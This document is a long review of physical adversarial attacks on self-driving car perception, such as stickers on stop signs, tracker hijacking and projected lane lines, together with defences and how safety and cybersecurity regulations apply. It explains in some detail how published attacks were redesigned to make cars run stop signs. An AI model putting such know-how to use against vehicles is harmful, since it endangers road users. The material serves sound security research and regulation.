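To see how much tracking matters, Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator. The attacks were ShapeShifter, the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, and a later design by Zhao and colleagues, which Shen's team simulated from its published success rates. The tests covered all 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three times of day and three kinds of weather.

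ShapeShifter hid the stop sign in more than 90 per cent of frames within 10 metres, but the car ran the sign only at 10 mph. It stopped correctly at every speed from 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks never caused a violation.

The car usually stopped because its tracker had created a track for the sign before the attack became strong. Speed mattered because the tracker deleted tracks after two seconds. At 10 mph the car travels nine metres in that time, roughly the range over which ShapeShifter worked best. At 30 mph it travels 27 metres, and with the gentle braking the researchers chose, it has to start slowing about 26 metres from the sign.

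From the frame-by-frame results alone, one would have expected the car to run the sign in most of these conditions. A high attack success rate against the perception component is therefore weak evidence of danger unless the misses also happen at the right distance and last long enough.

The simulator seems to reproduce the detector's behaviour reasonably well. On 20 real drives past a printed ShapeShifter sign, the detector's confidence correlated with its confidence in the simulation at 0.75 on average, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The drives were at 10 mph and tested only the detector, so they don't confirm how a real car would have braked.

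### Turning a few errors into a lasting one

Jia and colleagues designed an attack called tracker hijacking, which exploits the way a car's tracker smooths out errors.

The tracker they studied uses a Kalman filter, a method that predicts where an object should be in the next frame from its position and velocity, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. It assigns a detection to an existing track if the detected rectangle overlaps enough with the predicted one. The attack works as follows:

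1. A patch on the back of a vehicle makes the detector lose the real rectangle and report a similar one slightly to the side.
2. The false rectangle still overlaps with the prediction, so the tracker assigns it to the vehicle's track.
3. The tracker calculates that the vehicle is moving sideways and shifts its next prediction in that direction.
4. The attack stops and the detector finds the real vehicle again, but its rectangle no longer overlaps enough with the prediction.
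5. The old track drifts on for up to two seconds with no vehicle behind it, while the real vehicle has no track until the detector has found it for 0.2 seconds.

A small shift is enough because the frames are close together in time. If the false rectangle is 0.3 metres to the side and the camera takes 30 frames per second, the vehicle seems to have moved sideways at 9 metres per second. Even if the filter passes on only a sixth of that speed, the track drifts three metres in two seconds, which is most of a lane's width.

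The attacker could make a parked car seem to pull out, so that the self-driving car behind it brakes hard, or make the vehicle ahead seem to leave the lane. The false obstacle is probably the greater threat, because it can last for two seconds, or 28 metres of travel at 50 km/h, whereas the real vehicle ahead is missing for only 0.2 seconds, or about three metres. Hiding the vehicle ahead becomes more dangerous if the patch keeps hiding it after its track has drifted away, because the attacker no longer has to outlast the two seconds for which the tracker keeps the track of an undetected vehicle.

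In tests on 20 video clips, the attack needed to fool the detector for two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an ordinary hiding attack succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. A single frame was enough in 30 or 50 per cent of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections.

These results come from an easier setting than a road. The researchers chose the clips by hand and altered each video frame separately, which a printed patch cannot do. They also counted an attack as successful once the tracker lost the real vehicle, without testing whether a car would then brake or crash. The experiment shows that the effects of a few well-placed errors can outlast the attack, but it only partly closes the AI-to-system gap.

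### Why the stop-sign attacks failed, and how a redesign succeeded

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined real camera footage with a simulated car. They printed altered stop signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance. They then made the simulated car miss the signs as often as the detectors had at each distance. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

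None of the earlier attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the best had a component-level success rate of 71.2 per cent. That figure exaggerates the attack's effect because it is an average over nine distance bands, and the detector, YOLOv2, could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, an ordinary stop sign would have a "success rate" of about 66 per cent.

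Another attack failed because it rarely hid the sign just before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and YOLOv3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. The system was therefore already tracking the sign before the car reached the last point where it could stop in time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues traced these failures to how the designers had optimised their patterns. To make a pattern work at different distances, the designers had sampled the sign's size in the image evenly. But a sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records the sign at a width of s pixels in a number of frames proportional to 1/s². The camera therefore records twice as many frames while the sign grows from 20 to 40 pixels as while it grows from 40 to 80. Even sampling instead gives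 the 40-to-80 range twice as much weight as the 20-to-40 range.

The redesign, called SysAdv, samples each size s with probability proportional to 1/s². It also concentrates on the stretch of road that determines whether the car stops, from where the detector first finds a normal sign to where braking must begin. Each change alone raised the violation rate to between 20 and 30 per cent on average, and together they raised it to about 70 per cent.

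| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10%, after a further adjustment |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The component-level figures changed much less. On YOLOv5, the redesign raised the attack's average success rate over all distances from 41 to 62 per cent, while the number of runs with a violation at 35 mph rose from none to all ten.

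When a published attack fails against a car, the manufacturer therefore can't conclude that the car is safe. The attack may have failed because its designer made a poor choice, which the next designer can correct. Also, if a test produces no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The failures also depended on the car's settings. With gentler braking and a tracker that deleted an object after five missed frames, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in half of the runs at 35 mph. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it has to begin about 36 metres from the sign instead of 20, and at the longer distance the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

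The earlier attacks did not fail against every kind of object. Wang, Luo and colleagues also simulated the adversarial T-shirt, and the car hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs with the original pattern and 82 per cent with the redesigned one. These rates are higher than the shirt's frame-by-frame results would suggest. But the comparison includes no pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the collisions may have happened because the detectors were poor at finding anyone from far enough away.

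The simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame, as in the 6 per cent case of the 26-look example. This assumption favours the car, because the tracker would delete the sign more often if real misses came in long runs. Other assumptions favour the attacker, who knew the detector's inner workings and faced a car that relied on its camera to find the sign. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how well the attack would work on a real automated car.

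### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a car on the market in real driving conditions. A test of one car doesn't establish how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They presented the results at NDSS in February 2025. They estimate that the findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the country in 2023.

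The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. They designed the patterns on publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars' secret software. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, detector and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

Yet some of the attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars. One of these had succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time when its designers developed it on one research model and tested it on another. The published success rates were therefore poor predictors of how attacks would perform on real cars, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

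The overall rate of 6.7 per cent also applies to an attacker who picks a combination blindly. Someone who could buy or rent the car could test all the patterns in private and use only the one that worked. That attacker would have a reliable method against one model of car, which is a narrower threat than a general attack but a more serious one than the overall rate implies.

Wang, Xie and colleagues think a design they call spatial memorisation is one major reason for the low rate. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it passes that location. A tracker normally drops an object within about three seconds of its last detection, but these cars kept the sign stored however long they took to reach it.

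With a memory like this, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, but an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability pᵢ at moment i, and the moments are independent, then

P(hiding succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the 26-look example, an attack that works in 90 per cent of frames would hide a real sign on about 6 per cent of approaches but create a false one on almost all of them. Wang, Xie and colleagues proved that, under their model, hiding a sign is never easier than making a false one appear, and calculated that the gap in success rates can exceed 93 percentage points. When they rescored earlier attacks to account for the memory, some with reported success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge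 of the model under attack.

The results for DiffSign, which uses pictures that only a machine recognises as signs, fit this account. Ma and colleagues report a 97 per cent success rate on the sign-recognition systems of two production cars. The two teams used different attacks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that remembering signs protects a car against one kind of attack while exposing it to the other. For example, a car that has briefly accepted a false 5 km/h limit may remember that limit until it has passed the false sign.

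All these cars had driver assistance, and the hiding tests checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. No car drove itself through a junction. A robotaxi may have a map that lists the stop sign, which would make the sign harder still to hide, but it has no driver to notice a sign missing from the display.

### Small cars on a track in 2026

A simulator may leave out delays and noise that occur in real hardware. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran attacks on two small robotic vehicles that use a single camera to follow a track. They took their main measurements on one of the vehicles. They ran each attack ten times, and each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

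Most of the attacks required an attacker who had already broken into the vehicle's software and could alter its images, change its steering commands or delay its frames. Only one could be carried out physically. In that attack, the researchers projected false lane lines onto the track, and the average steering deviation rose from 0.018 in normal driving to 0.274 on the vehicle's internal scale, about 15 times as much. The projection didn't slow the computer down, so a monitor that checked only for overloaded software would have missed it.

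The effect on steering was direct because the vehicle's neural network turned each image straight into a point to steer towards, with no tracker, map or second sensor to help correct errors. This made the vehicle a much easier target than the production cars that kept detected signs in memory.

The most useful result for larger cars may concern timing. On a simple track, dropping or delaying frames cut the frame rate by about 75 per cent but changed the steering very little. But if a car approaching an altered stop sign had only six frames instead of 26, its chance of missing the sign in every frame would rise from 6 to 53 per cent, assuming independent errors. This attack needs access to the car's software, but an overloaded computer could lose frames without any attacker.

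The vehicles travelled at only one to two metres per second, roughly walking pace. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering deviation and did not record collisions or lane departures. They caution that the results may not carry over to larger vehicles with several sensors.

### The Tempe collision

The 2018 Uber collision in Tempe shows how unstable classification can end in a crash without an attacker. According to the NTSB's report, the software's classification of Elaine Herzberg and its prediction of her movement changed in the last seconds before the crash. The table summarises the sequence.

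| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between none and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | None |
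| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road throughout. Because the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, it predicted that she would either stay still or move along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The NTSB also found that the designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

When the software finally predicted that she would be in the car's path, the car was about 23 metres away, too close to stop even without the one-second wait that Uber had programmed.

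Tracker hijacking is an attack that makes the software lose the history it needs to predict an object's movement, even though the detector finds the object again. A similar failure occurred in Tempe without an attack, because the classifier could not settle on a class for the object. A test that checked only whether the sensors detected something in each frame would have recorded success for most of the last five seconds before the crash.

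## Defences and what they can guarantee

Trackers and sign memories stop many attacks, but engineers built them mostly to smooth out ordinary errors, and a redesigned attack got past some of them. Defences designed against a deliberate attacker support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that a known attack fails. A stronger one is that a certain kind of attack is harder to carry out, even with a new pattern. The strongest is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, such as any attack using a sticker below a certain size.

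### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on attacked images. In the notation of the attack formula, engineers look for parameters θ that

minimise E[max L(F(x + δ; θ), y)], with the maximum taken over every allowed δ

In the maximisation, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model most wrong about the image x. The engineer chooses θ to minimise this worst-case error, averaged over the training images (E). In practice, a computer searches for a damaging patch for each image in a batch, adjusts θ so that the model is less wrong about the patched images, and searches again, because the old patches work less well on the changed model.

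Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. If training uses a ten-step search for an approximate solution, each round takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual, and the model learns to resist only the patches that such a search finds. Wei and colleagues cite a study by Rao and colleagues in which training with patches in fixed places did not protect a model against an attacker who chose the place. The problem is worse for detectors because an object, and a patch on it, can be almost anywhere in the image. *IPG* (2025) calls it impractical to generate a new patch for every training step.

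*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial training lowered a YOLO detector's mean average precision on ordinary images from 0.562 to 0.539. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed and false detections. The table shows how often digitally added patches succeeded in the paper's tests against the undefended detector, a detector trained on attacked stop signs, and SAC, a defence that finds suspicious regions and blanks them out.

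| Attacked object and patch | No defence | Trained on attacked stop signs | Patch removal (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv pattern | 72.8% | 19.0% | 72.8% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 12.4% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 13.1% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 64.4% |

Adversarial training worked well on stop signs, but on people it barely affected one patch and made the other slightly more effective. SAC was good at removing the square patches with fine, busy textures that it was designed for, but it did not protect the stop sign. Both results support the claim that a known attack fails, but neither gives a reason to expect protection against an unforeseen pattern.

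### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker can usually study a car's defences first, because the car may be on sale for years before the attack. A test that reuses patches designed for an undefended model doesn't account for this knowledge. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester replaces F in the attack formula with the whole defended system, including any filter in front of the detector, and optimises the patch again.

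Jedi, another defence that Wu and colleagues tested, looks for patches by their visual disorder. They made a smooth version of the stop-sign pattern. Smoothness made the pattern weaker in general, but it succeeded more often against the detector with Jedi (48.3 per cent of the time) than against the undefended detector (37.5 per cent).

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images containing 94 types of patch. It found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, although those that used complex or randomly varying models resisted them relatively well.

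An adaptive evaluation can also be too weak. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. An attack may fail only because the tester, who is often the defence's designer, did not search hard enough.

### AdROD: a detector that changes with every frame

AdROD, which Wu and colleagues released in August 2026, is designed to make hiding attacks harder in general. It generates new versions of the detector for each camera frame, so an attacker who prints a pattern in advance cannot know which detectors the pattern will have to fool. It never trains on attacked images.

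The new versions come from a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the parameters of another network. Generating every parameter of a modern detector this way would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters. AdROD generates only a small correction to each layer:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ is the layer's original table of parameters and Θ′ is the new one. B and A are smaller tables, B with four columns and A with four rows, and multiplying them gives a table the size of Θ. For a layer with 256 rows and 256 columns, the hypernetwork produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

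AdROD uses the same random numbers to produce a correction and to shuffle the image's pixels within blocks of four by four. Each version of the detector has learned to work with its own shuffling, so the shuffling disrupts an adversarial pattern more than it disrupts the detector. The stop-sign attack succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when only the parameters varied, 49.8 per cent with shuffling alone, and 19.5 per cent with both.

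In its always-on mode, AdROD runs ten versions of the detector on every frame and checks where they disagree. A patch rarely suppresses all ten equally, so a weak detection on which they disagree is more likely to be a real object under attack than an ordinary false alarm, and AdROD keeps it. In its on-demand mode, AdROD runs only the original detector until an object the car was tracking vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames.

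The always-on mode kept the success rates of the five attacks in the table between 9 and 25 per cent. Its precision score on ordinary images was 0.541, about the same as after adversarial training.

Wu and colleagues also attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and approached it from 20 metres. The undefended detector failed in 78 per cent of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD, the detector failed in an average of 2.5 per cent of frames over the approach in always-on mode and 5.8 per cent in on-demand mode. AdROD did less well on a recording from a vehicle security challenge, made at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera, where the attacks succeeded in 22 to 35 per cent of frames, compared with 72 to 76 per cent without it.

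In a driving simulator, neither mode missed an attacked stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h, and only the on-demand mode occasionally missed one at 40 km/h. However, the always-on mode slowed the detector from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4 on a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles. At 5.4 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 2.6 metres between frames. The on-demand mode averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack.

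The strongest attacker that Wu and colleagues considered knows everything about AdROD except the random numbers it will draw. That attacker can still optimise a patch to work on average across many generated detectors. The best such patch succeeded 25.7 per cent of the time, only moderately above the 19.5 per cent for a patch designed without knowledge of AdROD.

That result is encouraging, but stronger attacks probably exist. Patches optimised on ten generated detectors succeeded only 15 to 18 per cent of the time, less often than the patch whose designer ignored the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the simpler patch, so knowing more should not lower the success rate. Wu and colleagues explain that fooling ten detectors at once is a harder optimisation problem. That is plausible, but it also means that their search did not find the best available patch, and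 an attacker who searched for longer might succeed more than 25.7 per cent of the time.

AdROD also does not address phantoms or false signs, and the on-demand mode may never switch on if a patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view.

### A vote that a small patch cannot overturn

A certified defence relies on a proof that covers all attacks within certain limits, rather than on a search for attacks. One type, which Wei and colleagues call (de)randomised smoothing, hides most of the image and takes a classifier's vote on the part left visible.

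Suppose a picture of a sign is 100 pixels wide. The software covers everything except a vertical strip 10 pixels wide, classifies what it can see, and repeats this with the strip starting at each of the 100 columns, wrapping round at the edge. The result is 100 votes. An attacker now adds a patch 5 pixels wide. The patch can affect a vote only if it overlaps the visible strip, and it overlaps at most

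5 + 10 − 1 = 14

of the strips, wherever it is and whatever its pattern. If 70 strips voted for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit" before the attack, the worst the patch can do is switch 14 votes from one class to the other. The result is then 56 to 44, and "stop" still wins. With an original vote of 60 to 40, the same patch could produce 46 to 54 and change the answer.

A patch that can change Δ votes can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2Δ, because each switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. The software can certify any image whose winning class leads by more than that. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker designs the patch or what they know, so it holds against adaptive attackers too. However, the method loses accuracy because a narrow strip of the image often shows too little to recognise anything.

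### Two masks on a traffic sign

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence by Xiang and colleagues, masks a small square of the image and leaves the rest visible. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German traffic signs. For one classifier, the images were 32 pixels wide and the attacker's patch was 5 by 5 pixels. A grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 9 by 9 pixels, ensures that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

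The software classifies the picture once under each mask and proceeds as follows:

1. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, it returns that minority answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any sign that, before the attack, the classifier reads correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. Once the attacker adds a patch, the mask that covers it still gives the right answer, so a unanimous answer must be right. If the right answer is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the test in step 2, because the patch stays hidden wherever the second mask is placed. A wrong minority answer always fails the test, because one of the second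 masks covers the patch and restores the right answer.

With normally trained classifiers, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of the pictures. A mask in the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits that distinguish a 30 from an 80. They then trained the classifiers on pictures with pairs of masks, which raised the certified share to 60.0 per cent for the better classifier. Its accuracy on unattacked signs, with the defence running, fell from 96.1 to 93.7 per cent.

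The same classifier correctly classified 85.7 per cent of pictures with real adversarial patches. Those patches targeted the undefended classifier, so a better attack could lower the figure, but no single patch of the stated size could reduce it below 60.0 per cent on these pictures. The gap between the two figures roughly measures how much remains unknown without a strong adaptive attack.

The evidence is limited to 2,000 pictures and digital patches. If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills the picture, the guarantee covers only one square sticker about 9 centimetres across. It does not cover several stickers spread over the sign, a ring around its edge or infrared light across its whole face, all of which researchers have used in attacks.

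### The best certified results, and why video is harder

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For patches covering 2 per cent of the image, it reports 75.5 per cent, against 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser, and its method needs one round of masks instead of two. The theorems in the main text prove that the masks cover the patch wherever it is. A guarantee also requires a proof that the final vote is then correct, so it is safer to treat the 75.5 per cent as a claim that others have yet to check.

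These percentages describe clean test images whose correct labels the researchers know. A car on the road has neither the correct label nor any assurance that the picture is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking check can never certify a picture on which a patch has fooled the classifier. Masking the patch changes the classifier's answer, and the check requires the answers under every mask to match. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the car's software cannot verify whether the guarantee applied.

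MRCert uses up to four masks at a time to certify such pictures as well. It reached a certified accuracy of 35.1 per cent on ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches. An earlier paper by largely the same team, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), aims for the weaker guarantee that a harmful patch will trigger a warning.

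Detection is harder to certify than classification because a detector has to find an unknown number of objects, some of which are tiny in the image. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide is about 12 pixels wide at 40 metres. A mask large enough to cover a 16-pixel patch can cover the whole person, and a detector that then reports nobody is correct about the masked image.

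The best-known attempt is ObjectSeeker, which hides different parts of the image in turn and runs an ordinary detector on each version. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), its certified robustness against patches that hide objects was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, and its performance on clean images fell by about 1 per cent. However, Wu and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. On their computer it would process one frame every 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres. In their tests it also failed to reduce the effect of a patch fixed to a car, because it works less well when the patch overlaps the object.

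In video, a patch grows in the image as the car approaches. With the same camera, a 60-centimetre-wide poster appears 15 pixels wide at 40 metres and 60 pixels wide at 10 metres. A certificate for patches up to 32 pixels wide would stop applying once the car came within about 19 metres.

Two certified detections in a row could be enough to create a track and make the car brake, so a proof covering the car's whole approach to an object would not need to certify every frame. But the two detections would have to come early, while the object still looks small and is hardest to certify. Lyu and colleagues leave video to future work.

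### Comparing sensors, maps and movement

Engineers can also leave the detector unchanged and check its output against other information the car has. These checks can make an attack much harder, but each one fails in some situations, including some with no attacker.

Comparing sensors is an effective way to detect a projected pedestrian, who appears in the camera image but returns no body-shaped cluster of LiDAR points. The comparison fails when the false data agree, as in the frustum attack. Gupta and Passerone note that the fusion models in that attack's evaluation included some that combined features and some that combined finished tracks. The comparison also fails when an object's shape deceives both sensors, because their data don't disagree. Steam from a manhole can cause the opposite problem by returning LiDAR points where there is no obstacle.

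A map helps most with permanent signs. If stickers hide a stop sign that is on the map, the car can stop anyway. But a temporary sign at roadworks is missing from the map, and a car that ignored it would break the law. As a compromise, the car could obey an unmapped sign that makes it more cautious but require confirmation of one that permits more speed. An attacker could still slow the car with a poster that it reads as a 5 km/h limit.

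The map can show that a traffic light exists but not its current colour, so it cannot be used to detect an attack that makes red look green.

Software can also check a sign against general knowledge. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Gürel and colleagues that combines several models through logical rules. For example, the word "stop" is enough to identify a stop sign, and an octagonal shape is necessary for one. A classifier that reports a speed limit on an octagonal sign must be wrong. These rules would be of little use if snow hid both the word and the outline.

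Motion checks use the fact that real objects do not jump or vanish. AdROD's on-demand mode relies on one such check. Most objects shrink or slide out of view before they disappear, so a nearby stop sign that suddenly vanishes suggests an attack. A parked car that seems to move sideways at 9 metres per second, as in the tracker hijacking example, is also implausible. An attacker could shift the false rectangle in smaller steps, so that the car appears to drift at the speed of an ordinary lane change, but would have to fool the detector for longer.

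The most dangerous mistake for a motion check is to treat an object as suspect merely because it appeared suddenly, as a child does when running out from behind a van. The check should not delay braking for such an object, though it can reasonably treat a sudden disappearance as suspect.

### Slowing or stopping when sources disagree

A failed check shows that the sources disagree, but not which one is wrong. The cautious response is to slow down or stop, but a check that runs all day on every car will raise many false alarms.

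Suppose a check that compares a car's data sources raises a false alarm every 10,000 miles, while real attacks occur once every 10 million miles. There would be 1,000 false alarms for every attack. A fleet that drives 380,000 miles a day, roughly Waymo's distance, would have 38 false alarms daily. If each caused an emergency stop, some would lead to rear-end collisions and others would leave the car blocking traffic. Automatic stopping also helps an attacker who wants to block a road, because making two sources disagree is easier than deceiving the whole car.

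Slowing gently is usually a better first response. Reducing speed from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 23 metres to 10, on the earlier assumptions, and gives the car several more sensor frames to resolve the conflict between its sensors. Slowing by this much at 2 m/s² takes about 31 metres, so it works only if the conflict appears early. When a possible pedestrian is already 20 metres ahead, the car has to brake hard at once, even though the detection may be false.

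## Whether a safety case can cover deliberate attack

No current defence stops every physical attack, so a manufacturer has to decide what its safety case should claim about the attacks that remain. The standards make this harder because each deals with a different cause of harm, and an altered road sign does not fit neatly under any of them.

### Where a sticker on a sign belongs

| Cause of harm | Main rules | Example |
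|---|---|---|
| A fault in electronics or software | ISO 26262 | A loose connection blacks out a camera |
| A limit of a system that works as designed | ISO 21448 | Low sun makes the software misread a sign |
| A cyber attack | ISO/SAE 21434, UN Regulation No. 155 | An intruder changes the braking software |
| An error particular to AI | ISO/PAS 8800 | The training images included too few snow-covered signs |

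ISO 26262 is the easiest standard to rule out because it covers malfunctions, and a detector that misreads a sign with stickers on it is still working as its engineers built it.

ISO 21448 looks like a better fit. It covers systems that have no fault but behave dangerously when road conditions, such as low sun, expose a limit in their design. The standard calls these triggering conditions, and engineers have to look for them, estimate how often cars will meet them and reduce the danger. Stickers placed on a stop sign at random would count. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so if someone chose the same stickers to fool a car, the problem arguably passes to the cybersecurity engineers.

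The motive of the person who marks a sign affects how engineers should estimate the risk, though not how the car fails. Suppose random graffiti makes a detector miss one stop sign in 100,000, while an optimised pattern makes it miss the sign on 60 per cent of approaches. A team that tested only random graffiti would correctly report a tiny risk from graffiti but learn almost nothing about the risk from an attack.

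The method in ISO/SAE 21434 suits attacks better. Engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, so they do not need to know how often it has happened. Feasibility depends on the time, skill, equipment, opportunity and knowledge of the vehicle that the attack requires. LiDAR spoofing would rate as fairly difficult because it takes skill and equipment worth thousands of dollars. An attack using a poster would become easy once somebody published a pattern that worked on a particular car. The standard applies to a vehicle's electronic systems and their interfaces. A stop sign is neither, but the camera that reads it is arguably an interface, which would be enough for the standard to cover an attack that puts a sticker on the sign.

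ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two safety standards to AI. It covers errors in a model's output, including those caused by its training data, so engineers have a reason to ask why a classifier identifies a sign by its edges instead of its number. They still need a cybersecurity analysis of who might exploit that weakness.

In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao found that ISO/SAE 21434 has too little detail about attacks on perception. Gao made similar criticisms of the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles and the UN's rules for automated lane keeping. However, a lack of detail is a weaker complaint than an exclusion, because manufacturers can apply ISO/SAE 21434's process for finding threats to threats not listed in the standard.

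### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN commission that hosts the forum on vehicle rules (UNECE), has more force than the ISO standards because manufacturers need approval under it in the countries that apply it. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" but does not define a cyber threat.

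Manufacturers must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that considers every threat listed in an annex and "any other relevant risk". If they don't, the authority must refuse approval.

The annex does not mention road signs or lane markings. Its closest entries are interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox, so an attack can count even if nobody breaks into the software. Putting tape over a LiDAR is much like using the magnet, and aiming a laser at the LiDAR is clearly interference with a sensor.

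A sign with stickers on it is a harder case because the camera records it accurately, but the detector then misinterprets the image. The sign is also outside the vehicle, whereas the magnet appears under the heading of physical manipulation of systems.

The sticker probably falls under "any other relevant risk". The annex lists effects on a vehicle's safe operation among the possible impacts of an attack, and a manufacturer that knows about attacks on sign detectors would struggle to call them irrelevant. But this is an interpretation, and an authority could accept a risk assessment that omits the sticker. Gao also considers the regulation's coverage of sensor attacks limited.

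The protections listed in the annex match the sticker attack even less closely than the listed threats do. For example, the car must verify that satellite positioning messages are authentic and unaltered, but a stop sign carries no digital signature to verify. To counter interference with sensors, the annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, but these controls would not stop a laser beam. An entry on falsified data is more useful because it suggests comparing different sources of information, as a car can do with its camera and a map. If a listed protection isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another.

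Whether an altered sign counts as a cyber attack also affects what regulators learn. UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for attacks, help investigate any that occur and report to the authority at least once a year. A manufacturer that treats a misread sign as an ordinary perception error might never include it in these reports.

In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a supplement that clarifies the regulation's scope, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

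### UN guidance, a Dutch proposal and the British principles

The UN's guidance on its automated driving rules covers how a car should perform in normal driving, in critical situations and after failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on the draft of May 2026, describes the guidance as supporting the rules "without introducing new obligations". The guidance could therefore explain how a safety case should deal with altered signs, but could not create a duty that the rules lack.

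In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through an "AI management system", which manufacturers would run alongside their existing systems for safety, cyber security and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover the whole life of a model, from its data and development to testing, later changes and monitoring on the road. Tests with deliberate attacks would fit into such a system, and nobody would first have to decide whether an adversarial sticker is a safety problem or a security problem.

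The Dutch proposal would regulate how a company organises its work instead of setting technical requirements, and one of its aims is to avoid AI test procedures for particular products. Such rules would not go out of date with each new kind of model, but a company could follow a well-documented process and still test its cars only against weak attacks.

Britain's Department for Transport left cyber resilience out of its draft safety principles because it considers the subject "best dealt with elsewhere". The principles are meant to guide one decision, whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The department has set out its emerging approach to cyber security in a separate call for evidence on the wider regulatory framework.

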